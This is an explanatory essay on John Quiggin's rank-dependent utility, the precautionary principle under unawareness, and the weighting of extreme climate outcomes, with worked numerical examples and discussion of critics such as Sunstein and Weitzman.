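# John Quiggin's decision theory under uncertainty and its bearing on catastrophic AI risk

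## How does rank-dependent utility weigh a rare disaster?

John Quiggin is an economist at the University of Queensland who has worked on choice under uncertainty, environmental economics and public policy. He created rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice in which the weight a person gives to an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes, from worst to best.

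Rank-dependent utility is part of decision theory, the study of how people choose, or should choose, when they do not know what the outcomes will be. Rare disasters are a hard case. A dam failure or a severe pandemic may have far less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year but do far more harm than any ordinary loss. How much to spend on preventing one depends on how much weight a very small probability should get, and the same question applies to a catastrophe caused by AI.

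### Expected utility and the Allais paradox

Expected utility is the standard rule for choice under risk. A person assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much they value it, then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. A 1% chance of disaster therefore counts one hundredth as much as a certain disaster, and cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% is worth as much as cutting it from 0.5% to zero.

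John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions will choose as if following this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes independence, the condition that has drawn much of the criticism. If two gambles share a component, replacing it with the same alternative in both should not change which gamble a person prefers.

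In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. In a 1974 experiment, 17 of 29 subjects showed this pattern.

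No set of utilities can produce both answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million means that u(1) is greater than 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) being greater than 0.10u(5). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million means that 0.10u(5) is greater than 0.11u(1). The two problems differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options include in one problem and neither includes in the other. People seem to mind an extra 1% chance of winning nothing far more when they could have had a certain prize.

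### Weighting outcomes by rank

An obvious fix is to let people overweight small probabilities. The economist J. Handa proposed such a model in 1977, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a similar idea in the first version of prospect theory in 1979. In Handa's model, a person transforms each probability separately, multiplies it by the value of its outcome, and adds the results as before.

Weighting each outcome's probability separately can lead a person to choose the worse of two gambles. Suppose someone treats a 1% chance as if it were 4%, and a 2% chance as if it were 6.2%. A 2% chance of losing $100 then counts as a loss of $6.20. Splitting that risk into a 1% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing $99 gives a better gamble, because the total chance of a loss is the same and one of the losses is a dollar smaller. But with a weight of 4% on each loss, the better gamble counts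 as a loss of nearly $8, so the person chooses the first one.

With more outcomes, the results become absurd. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, considered a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different prizes, none worth more than about 1.001. On standard estimates, separate weighting makes the gamble as good as a certain 6.9. Each prize gets a weight of about 5.5%, so the 99 weights add up to roughly 5.5, although the probabilities add up to 0.99. Preferring the gamble to a certain amount larger than any of its prizes violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one should not choose a gamble if another option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some.

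Quiggin came to the problem while he was a civil servant at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics in Canberra and working on an honours thesis. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that he was one of many readers who spotted the error in Handa's paper and wrote to the journal, and that thinking about how to correct the error led him to the new theory.

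In *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982), Quiggin started from the idea that equally probable outcomes need not deserve equal weight. He asked the reader to imagine someone whose wage could fall anywhere between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 for each exact figure. The same person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. It seems reasonable to weight the million-dollar job differently from a particular wage in the middle of the range, even though the probabilities are the same.

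To build this in, order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The value of the gamble is

V = Σ hᵢ u(xᵢ), where hᵢ = q(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − q(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

Here u is the utility function, q is the probability weighting function, which rises from q(0) = 0 to q(1) = 1, and hᵢ is the decision weight of outcome i. The function q transforms cumulative probabilities, where the cumulative probability of outcome i is the chance of getting that outcome or a worse one. The decision weight hᵢ is the increase in the transformed probability when outcome i is included, so the worst outcome has weight q(p₁). The weights add up to 1 because each increase starts where the previous one ended and q rises from 0 to 1. If q(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

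In the split gamble above, losing $100 now gets a weight of 4%, and losing $99 gets the rest of the 6.2%, about 2.2%. The total weight on losing is the same as in the unsplit gamble, and the better gamble is valued about two cents higher. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, illustrates the difference with a row of columns whose heights are prizes and whose widths are weights. When two prizes become equal, their columns merge. Quiggin's rule keeps their total width the same, while separate weighting makes the merged column wider or narrower, so the value of the gamble jumps.

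The Allais choices are possible whenever q(0.01) is greater than q(0.90) − q(0.89). This means that raising the probability of winning nothing, the worst outcome, from 0% to 1% carries more weight than raising it from 89% to 90%.

The weight given to a disaster depends on the shape of q, which the formula does not specify. A pessimistic person has a concave q, which gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities and the best outcomes less. With q(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², for example, a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of almost 2%, and a 1% chance of the best outcome gets only 0.01%. Experiments have more often pointed to an inverse S, steep at both ends and flat in the middle, which overweights both extremes. Someone with weights of that shape may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If a project has a 1% chance of ruin and a 1% chance of spectacular success, they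 overweight both, so the theory does not generally favour caution in such cases.

### A 1% disaster

When the only two outcomes are disaster and normal life, cutting the probability of disaster from p to p/2 is worth [q(p) − q(p/2)] times the gap in utility between them. Under expected utility, the same cut is worth p/2 times that gap.

Calculating weights requires a specific q. One illustration is the function that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to choices about losses: q(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.69. This function violates a restriction in Quiggin's 1982 theory, that q(½) = ½, because it gives an even chance a weight of about 45%.

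With this function a 1% disaster gets a decision weight of 3.97%, about four times its probability, and a 0.5% disaster gets 2.50%. Halving the 1% risk therefore removes 1.46 percentage points of weight, where expected utility with the same utilities removes half a point, so the cut is worth about 2.9 times as much. Removing the remaining 0.5% is worth five times what it is under expected utility. This extra value for eliminating a risk fits the account of weighting in Tversky and Wakker's *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (1995), in which an event has more impact when it turns an impossibility into a possibility. In the middle of the scale, however, cutting a 50% risk of disaster to 49.5% is worth only about 0.6 times what it is under expected utility, although it also removes half a point of probability.

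At a probability of one in a million, the weight is 72 times the probability. Other functions give very different weights there. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) derives an inverse-S function from axioms, exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. The table compares this function, with α set to 0.65 for illustration, with the function just used and the pessimistic example above.

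| Weighting function | Weight of a 1% disaster | Value of halving a 1% risk (expected utility = 1) | Weight of a one-in-a-million disaster, as a multiple of its probability | Value of halving a one-in-a-million risk (expected utility = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, q(p) = p | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic, 1 − (1 − p)² | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Inverse S, c = 0.69 | 4.0% | 2.9 | 72 | 55 |
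| Inverse S, α = 0.65 | 6.7% | 3.1 | about 4,000 | about 1,300 |

The two inverse-S functions nearly agree on the value of halving a 1% risk, but they differ by a factor of more than 20 on the value of halving a one-in-a-million risk. The pessimistic function's multiplier stays at 2 however small the probability gets.

The data cannot settle the matter. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical sums of up to $400. The lowest probability they faced was 1%, and it appeared in only two of the gambles over losses. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a certain loss of $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss, but treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a certain loss of $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula only between 5% and 95%, and wrote that people may find very small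 probabilities "greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". So the figure of 72 comes from extending a curve to a probability four orders of magnitude below the lowest one tested. The result depends on which algebraic form the researcher chooses, and that choice matters most at very low probabilities, where there is the least evidence to check it.

### The 1994 correction and cumulative prospect theory

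Quiggin's 1982 paper also had a mathematical fault. He tried to derive the formula from conditions on preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility, but with independence restricted to 50–50 mixtures. These conditions were too weak to guarantee that q always rises or that it never exceeds 1. If q falls anywhere, some outcome can get a negative decision weight, which brings back the violations of dominance that the theory was meant to remove.

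In *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, Quiggin and Wakker (1994) repaired the derivation with what they called a minor modification. They required that a gamble between two outcomes gets no worse when the chance of the better one rises, and that a 50–50 gamble improves when either of its outcomes does. Later versions of the theory dropped the restriction that q(½) = ½. Quiggin had originally called the theory "anticipated utility" because he thought no other generalisation of expected utility could respect dominance. He adopted "rank-dependent" once it was clear many could.

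By then Tversky and Kahneman had adopted Quiggin's cumulative weighting. Their 1992 cumulative prospect theory applies it separately to gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as a person's present wealth. Cumulative weighting removed the need for a step in their 1979 theory in which people first discard obviously worse options. Quiggin's model uses a single weighting function for the whole range of outcomes, so a person who gives an even chance of a gain less than half the weight must give an even chance of a loss more than half, but all 25 students Tversky and Kahneman tested gave both less than half.

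A more basic dispute is whether rank matters at all. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) offered people gambles with three outcomes and lowered one of them until it fell from best to second best. They measured how large a cut in the worst outcome people would accept in exchange for a small increase in the remaining one. If rank matters, that amount should shift when the order changes, but they found no evidence of even a modest change in the weights. The results also posed a problem for the view that people weight each probability separately, regardless of rank, because the violations of dominance it implies did not appear. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people instead dislike complicated gambles.

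Wakker, who had helped develop the theory, replied that the sums were too small and the tasks too complex, so subjects fell back on rules of thumb. He pointed to an earlier experiment that used the same method with larger sums and mainly supported rank dependence, though it also found some violations. Wakker lists 59 reported violations of prospect theory but still considers the cumulative version the best descriptive theory available. That seems a fair ranking of the rival theories, but it is weaker support than one would want for a decision weight used to set a budget for disaster prevention.

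### Can the theory guide a choice?

Everything so far concerns how people choose, but whether they should choose this way was disputed from the beginning. Allais put his questions to Savage at a symposium in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory. On reflection, Savage judged his answers a mistake, comparable to holding contradictory beliefs, and kept the theory. Allais thought rationality requires ordering options consistently and respecting dominance, but he saw no good argument for requiring anything as strong as independence.

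Quiggin has mostly presented rank-dependent utility as a tool for economists. The publisher's description of his *Generalized Expected Utility Theory* (1992) describes the model more as an extension of expected utility, resting on weaker assumptions, than as a competitor to it. In *Generalised Utility Theories*, a paper on schemes to stabilise farmers' prices, Quiggin and Fisher (1989) noted that people often insure fully even when the premium exceeds the expected loss, which is never best under expected utility. A model that explains this behaviour is useful for predicting the effects of public policy, whether or not the behaviour is wise.

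In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. She compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot enjoy a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not want to risk having none. Expected utility theory can explain either preference only by assuming that a second cup is worth less than the first, which is false of the second drinker. Buchak's theory represents attitudes like the second drinker's with a separate risk function, r. Her theory generalises Quiggin's, but she applies r to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, whereas he applied q to the chance of doing no better. The two functions are linked by r(p) = 1 − q(1 − p), so a pessimist's q is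 concave and their r is convex.

The most discussed objection is that such a person will be inconsistent over time, as the Allais choice shows. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p², the pessimistic function in the table above. The certain million scores 1. The gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901, so the person takes the million. Now suppose they learn that the draw has landed in the 11% of cases where the two options differ. The gamble has become a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and scores about 1.65, so they want to switch. If the draw has landed in the other 89%, both options pay $1 million, so adding a small bonus to the gamble in those cases makes them want to switch there too. They prefer the safe option now but know that they will prefer the gamble whatever they learn.

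Briggs (2015), in a review of the book *Risk and Rationality*, describes two ways for a bookmaker to profit from this. The bookmaker can sell a customer the safe option, then reveal the information and charge a fee for switching to the gamble. The customer ends up with the gamble minus the fee, when they could have had the gamble for nothing. Or the bookmaker can charge the customer to withhold the information until they have chosen.

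Buchak answers that only a naive chooser, who takes whatever looks best at each step without thinking ahead, ends up paying the fee for switching. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, and no bookmaker can exploit them. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and will indeed pay not to learn the facts. Buchak argues that this is not irrational, because someone who knows they would switch cannot take the better course of refusing to pay, learning the facts and keeping the safe option anyway.

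For Briggs, a remaining problem is that the theory allows each step in a series of choices that together leave a person worse off than they needed to be. This looks serious for a public body. A safety regulator that paid to avoid learning about a hazard would be hard to defend, whatever its attitude to risk. Resolute choice avoids this problem but has another. Someone who plans over a lifetime faces many separate gambles, whose good and bad results tend to cancel out. The plan as a whole then carries so little risk that the theory's advice is close to that of expected utility. This second problem matters least for disasters, because the results don't cancel out when one possible loss is large enough to outweigh everything else in the plan.

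Even if all of Buchak's replies succeed, they show only that it is permissible to give a disaster a weight different from its probability. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she accepts maximising expected utility as sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary. On her view, a government that gave a disaster with a 1% probability a weight of 2% and a government that gave it a weight of 1% could both be rational. Her argument would give neither government grounds for multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by 72, a number that comes from 25 students' choices about much larger probabilities.

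## What does precaution require when some hazards are unforeseen?

Rank-dependent utility can only weight outcomes that someone has already listed. A hazard nobody has thought of has no probability to transform and no place in the ranking. Quiggin has approached such hazards through the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious hazard exists. A widely quoted version, from the 1998 Wingspread conference in Wisconsin, calls for precaution when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

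### Why estimates tend to be too hopeful

*The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin 2004) pointed out that several existing theories of choice already support some precaution. If a decision is irreversible and better information is expected, waiting has a value, known as option value, and an analysis that omits it favours irreversible projects. Probability weighting can count against a project with a small chance of severe harm. Aversion to ambiguity can too, because someone who cannot settle on one set of probabilities may consider several and judge each option by the least favourable.

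Each of these theories corrects a particular omission, and Quiggin wanted an account that did not depend on any one theory. He ordered the methods from the crudest to the most general. A planner who relies on a single best forecast leaves out unlikely disasters. Expected monetary value includes them but leaves out that a dollar matters more to people who have lost a great deal. Expected utility accounts for that but not for attitudes to probability. Rank-dependent utility adds those attitudes but still assumes that the probabilities are known. Each simpler method looks too optimistic by the standard of the next one.

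Quiggin's "incompleteness hypothesis" is that estimates of a project's benefits from any formal model, even the most general one available, will generally be too optimistic, and that the errors will be larger the less well people understand the problem.

Quiggin's paper offers suggestive evidence that analysts usually underestimate hazards. Planners of large infrastructure projects have a long record of overestimating returns. His main illustration is the Rasmussen report, a 1974 study of nuclear safety for the US government. The report traced possible chains of failures through a reactor and put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The report had considered that general kind of accident, but not the sequence of problems, including operators' mistakes, that made it worse. The economist William Nordhaus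 then used overall accident experience to raise the estimate for accidents that kill at least one person from 32 to about 2,000 per million reactor-years. Still, one large underestimate does not show that analysts usually underestimate hazards, and Quiggin does not count the hazards they overestimated.

Quiggin rejected any demand for proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt, because only a rule such as maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, could justify that demand. He thought maximin would make sense for environmental problems only if nature were a malevolent opponent. He preferred the approach of engineers, who calculate the best design and then add a safety margin based on experience and rules of thumb. No formula can set the size of the margin, because the formula would belong to another incomplete model.

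### Reasoning about what one has not thought of

Quiggin and the economist Simon Grant studied how people can reason about possibilities that have never occurred to them. *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) represents a decision as a tree of possible histories, each one a sequence of moves by nature and by the people involved. A person who is unaware of something sees the tree with some branches missing. She believes a project is safe if every branch she can see ends well, even when a missing branch ends in disaster.

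In this framework, nobody can believe that there is something they are unaware of. A person believes a statement only if it is true in every history she considers possible. She describes those histories in her own vocabulary, and she is aware of everything she can express in it, so "I am aware of everything" is true in all of them. This result depends on how one models awareness. Grant and Quiggin note that it fails in an older approach by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge.

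Induction offers a way around the problem. On Grant and Quiggin's definition, past experience supports a statement if the person believes it was true at some earlier time and does not believe it was ever false. Someone who has discovered a new possibility knows that "there is something I am unaware of" was true of her before the discovery. She can never establish that it was false, because she has no complete list of possibilities to compare with her own. Also, if she can see possibilities that everyone else has missed, she has probably missed some herself.

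By this definition, a single surprise supports the statement permanently, so a person who heeded it in every decision could hardly act. Grant and Quiggin therefore added a second inductive rule. Someone who has foreseen everything relevant in problems up to a certain level of complexity may treat a new problem of that level as a "small world", Savage's term for a simplified model that is adequate for the decision at hand. She can then maximise expected utility within that model. She has to set the complexity threshold from experience, and surprises remain possible below it.

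In an earlier paper, Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, had worked out when ignoring the unforeseen does no harm. Two conditions together are sufficient. Foreseen and unforeseen events must be statistically independent, and the person's utility must have the form

u = uᵣ + uᵤ + k uᵣuᵤ,

where uᵣ depends only on the foreseen events and choices, uᵤ depends only on the unforeseen ones, and k is a constant small enough to keep 1 + kuᵣ and 1 + kuᵤ positive. The option with the highest expected uᵣ is then also part of the best plan for someone who sees everything. An unexpected tax bill that arrives whichever option a person picks can satisfy these conditions. An unknown side effect of a drug cannot, because it happens only if someone takes the drug, so the unforeseen part of utility depends on a foreseen choice. Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent"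 and name the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for cases where they fail.

### When precaution pays

In the working paper *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012; journal version 2013), Grant and Quiggin apply these ideas to a project that may have a hidden hazard. An official can approve the project and gain a benefit B, or reject it and get nothing. She knows the project has a probability p of causing damage L, and B − pL is positive. She has not thought of a much larger damage, H, for which B − pH is negative. A study costing C would reveal whether the project carries the larger hazard.

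The official sees only part of the tree, so she approves the project without a study, which would cost money and could not change her decision. An observer who saw the whole tree would pay for the study if it were cheap enough, and would approve the project only if the study ruled out H.

The official cannot make the observer's calculation, but she can adopt a rule of thumb. Grant and Quiggin judge such rules by "ecological rationality", psychologists' term for how well a rule suits its environment. Quiggin's *A snippet on bounded rationality* gives the example of a fielder who catches a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. In the model, a rule is ecologically rational if its average payoff in the full tree is higher than that of maximising expected utility in the partial tree.

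The strong form of the precautionary principle applies only when there is a secure option, one that no surprise can affect. It rules out any strategy for which experience gives reason to believe in unforeseen events that would leave the official worse off than the secure option. The paper's main result is that this rule is ecologically rational if and only if the strategy that looks best in the partial tree is worth less, in the full tree, than the secure option. Grant and Quiggin state this without proof, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. The case for precaution therefore depends on bad surprises being frequent or harmful enough to cancel the riskier choice's calculated advantage.

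The strong form also has the awkward consequence of forbidding the study, because an official who paid for one and then rejected the project would be worse off by C than if she had rejected it at once. Grant and Quiggin therefore propose a modified form, which allows a strategy open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. Let v be the payoff from studying and then approving when there is no surprise, c the most she can lose when there is one, and π the probability of a bad surprise. The strategy is worth at least (1 − π)v − πc. A fallback counts only if v is greater than c, so this lower bound is positive, and the modified form does better than the strong form, whenever π is below one half.

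### A worked example

Suppose a regulator can keep an established pesticide or replace it with a new one whose calculated benefit is $4 million higher. Of the last 20 new pesticides it approved, three did harm that nobody had considered, at an average cost of $40 million each. That is $6 million per approval. On this record, the new pesticide is worth $2 million less than the old one, so the regulator should keep the old one. If one of the 20 had done unforeseen harm instead of three, the cost would be $2 million per approval, and the new pesticide would be the better choice. With two, the old and new pesticides would be equally good.

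The next case adds a $1 million study that reveals any hidden hazard in time to keep the old pesticide. The table gives average payoffs in millions of dollars, compared with keeping the old pesticide without a study.

| Bad surprises in 20 approvals | Approve without a study | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 1 | +2 | +2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | +2.6 |
| 3 | −2 | +2.4 |
| 16 | −28 | −0.2 |

Studying first is better than keeping the old pesticide as long as surprises occur in fewer than three-quarters of cases. This threshold is higher than the one-half in Grant and Quiggin's result because v is three times c here. The choice also depends on how many of the hidden hazards the study finds. If it found only half of them, and surprises occurred in three of 20 cases, studying first would lose an average of $0.3 million, and the regulator should keep the old pesticide.

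This arithmetic goes further than Grant and Quiggin, who hold that induction from past surprises does not yield well-defined probabilities and who justify a rule as a whole by its past performance. Treating the frequency of past surprises as a probability makes sense only if the new pesticide resembles the earlier ones. A short record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if the true rate of surprises were 10%, the break-even point, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 approvals. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 approvals, a clean record of 20 is almost uninformative.

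A clean record may also mean that nobody was in a position to notice a mistake. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They never skip a day, so nothing they observe contradicts the belief. Similarly, a regulator that approved pesticides without monitoring them afterwards could go a long time without a surprise.

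### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that the principle is literally paralysing. Every course of action carries some risk, including regulation, so the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. Quiggin's 2004 paper gives the good example of limiting nuclear power out of caution, which might lead to more coal-fired power, with poorly understood dangers of its own. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, raises the same difficulty about restricting AI, which could mean forgoing medical advances.

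In *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle*, a 2007 working paper, Quiggin limited the precautionary principle to complex systems where most surprises are bad. In those systems, the proponents of an action should show "reasonable grounds for belief" that it will not be harmful. His later model with Grant narrows the principle further by requiring a secure option. Quiggin and Grant accept that without such an option, every decision might violate the principle.

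This answers Sunstein's objection where one option is well understood and the other is not. His objection stands where both could bring bad surprises, as with nuclear power and coal. The 2007 paper presented its version as needing no status quo option, but the formal model does not support this. An official choosing between two poorly understood options has to compare how bad their surprises are likely to be, and the strong form does not help her do that.

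People may also disagree about which option is secure, because the innovation could be either limits on emissions or a doubling of the concentration of carbon dioxide, depending on whether they consider users of fossil fuels or the climate. Quiggin sided with limits because he thought their consequences were better understood than those of continued emissions. This is a judgement about the state of economics and climate science, and it cannot be derived from the model.

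Grant and Quiggin also object that critics such as Sunstein picture a single decision-maker weighing every risk. Often a company proposes a project and a regulator rules on it, and the company takes the benefit while the public bears any damage. If the regulator approves everything not known to be harmful, the company has no reason to pay for a study that could only lead to rejection, but if the regulator rejects projects that lack a study, a company that stands to gain enough will pay for one. Putting the burden of proof on the company can therefore produce information that would otherwise not exist. This seems a stronger defence of precaution than the appeal to a secure option, since it holds even when the regulator has no idea what the study will find. Sachs (2011) makes a related case from US chemicals law, arguing that strong precaution can offer practical guidance for reforming a system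 that protects people too little.

Another objection is that surprises can be good. Quiggin accepts that they are in some systems, and *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* includes an example. A funder can back a development project with predictable results or a research project with a lower calculated return. Grant and Quiggin consider a rule of backing the most promising research project as long as its calculated return is below the development project's by no more than a set amount. The rule is ecologically rational if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than that amount on average and tend to be larger for projects that already look better.

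The same reasoning can favour caution or boldness, depending on the record of past cases. In the pesticide example, suppose that two of the 20 approvals brought unforeseen benefits of $30 million each. These would add $3 million to the average payoff, and approving the new pesticide without a study would come out $1 million ahead, despite the three bad surprises. A regulator that counts only the bad surprises will be too cautious. It must also decide which past cases to include, and for a technology with few precedents that choice may determine the answer.

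Quiggin's later work on awareness includes a 2020 paper with Ani Guerdjikova on financial markets whose investors overlook some possible states of the economy. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) studies people whose languages differ in what they can express. It defines translations that give the closest available meaning, and shows that these preserve some logical relations but not all. This matters for the burden of proof because a company's scientists may be unable to convey a hazard fully to a regulator who lacks the concepts for it.

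Quiggin doubted in 2004 that adding an "unspecified" event to a standard model would yield useful insights, but Dominitz and Manski (2026) add one in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each possible state of the world, including an unlabelled one for everything not yet considered, a number between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs in the analysis. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. They then set limits on how good or bad the outcomes could be in the unlabelled state, and use the precautionary principle as an illustration. An official using this approach needs a limit on how much harm the unforeseen could do, but not a probability for it.

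## How much should the worst climate outcomes count?

Climate economists can attach rough probabilities to different amounts of warming, but they still have to ask how bad the worst case could be. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes could make expected losses grow without limit. Quiggin reached similar conclusions about policy, mostly from weaker assumptions.

### How a 5% chance can carry half the loss

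Suppose warming has a 95% chance of being 3°C and a 5% chance of being 8°C, and damage rises with the cube of warming. In arbitrary units, 3°C does 27 units of damage and 8°C does 512. Weighted by probability, these are 25.65 and 25.6, so the 8°C outcome accounts for half the expected damage. Its share is 27% if damage rises with the square of warming, and 12% if damage is proportional to warming.

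This is ordinary expected utility, without the extra weight on bad outcomes that rank-dependent utility allows. The tail matters because the damage function is convex, so each further degree of warming does more harm than the last.

Convexity also makes uncertainty a reason to do more about climate change. In *Uncertainty and climate change* (2009), Quiggin took a central projection of 3.5°C of warming, which might cost 5–10% of GDP in the long run. The projection could be wrong in either direction. No warming would cost nothing, but 7°C would be "utterly catastrophic", so the average loss is larger than the loss at 3.5°C. He noted that the prospect of learning more partly offsets this reason to do more. The best plan may start with slower emissions cuts, as long as governments build the capacity to cut quickly if warming looks worse than expected.

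In *Uncertainty and Climate Change Policy*, Quiggin (2008) added risk aversion to the argument. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and cutting emissions helps most in the cases where climate change has made people poorest. He estimated perhaps a 5% chance of extreme outcomes, including the extinction of most species and threats to civilisation.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then.

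He used a standard utility function in which marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−η). Here C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. At 1% of today's consumption, it is worth 10,000 times as much as today, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

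If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with a known spread, very low consumption is so improbable that expected marginal utility stays finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads to allow for this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they grow more extreme.

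Each halving of consumption multiplies marginal utility by four. Under the normal distribution, each halving cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before, and this factor soon exceeds four. Under the Student-t distribution, the factor shrinks towards one, so far enough into the tail, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls. More observations move this point further out but never remove it. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption therefore has no finite limit, a result known as the dismal theorem.

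Weitzman thought climate change was a natural case for the theorem because people have no experience of very large warming. He guessed that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He based these guesses on 22 studies and added an allowance for methane and carbon dioxide released by the warming itself. He called the guesses "wildly uncertain" and said his argument did not depend on them.

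### A floor under consumption

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption could not fall below some floor, D. He based the floor on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. For an individual, it is very roughly 100 times annual consumption. Weitzman's parameter, λ, plays the same role for civilisation, or perhaps for all life on Earth, and he presumed it was much higher. With η = 2, the floor is

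D = 1 / (1 + λ),

so a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

The result is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ. Marginal utility at the floor is about 10,000 times today's in the first case and about a million times in the second. Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life. In his model, the share given up to avoid a catastrophe with probability q is qλ / (1 + qλ), so for the same 0.5% chance it is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Weitzman doubted that anyone could estimate λ to better than a factor of ten.

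The 83% in this example comes from ordinary expected utility and the very high value placed on survival. The example involves one outcome with a known probability, so it does not need a fat tail. A fat tail matters when the severity of the loss is open-ended, because the answer then also depends on how far into the tail the analyst looks.

Weitzman wanted economists to stop presenting cost-benefit estimates as if they were precise, and to study extreme cases more than likely ones. He also called for research on geoengineering as an emergency measure, but he did not recommend spending nearly everything on climate change.

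### Quiggin's calculation without fat tails

In *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events* (2018), Quiggin asked how much of Weitzman's conclusion holds without fat tails or unlimited losses. The phrase "extremely unlikely" comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses it for outcomes with a probability between 0 and 5%. Quiggin pointed out that many risks people take seriously fall in this range. The annual risk of death in the United States is about 1%, but it would be absurd to ignore death when deciding whether to smoke.

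The main uncertainty in his model is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He gave it a thin-tailed normal distribution with a mean of 3.5°C and a 10% chance of exceeding 6°C. He then divided the distribution into 20 equally likely bands and used the midpoint of each, so the worst case he counted was the 97.5th percentile.

In his damage function, the first degree of warming does no net harm, and damage then rises as a power of the warming above 1°C. The paper gives this power as 2.25 in one place and 2.5 in another. It gives the loss from 2°C of warming as 2% of income, but the figures in its tables fit a power of 2.5 and a loss of 1%.

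Quiggin gave three reasons why the tail matters so much. If climate sensitivity is high, each tonne of carbon dioxide causes more warming, each degree of warming does more damage because the damage function is convex, and each dollar of damage matters more because people are poorer. These effects multiply. If each is twice as large in the worst tenth of cases as in the rest, an extra tonne does eight times as much harm in those cases, and they account for 47% of the expected harm.

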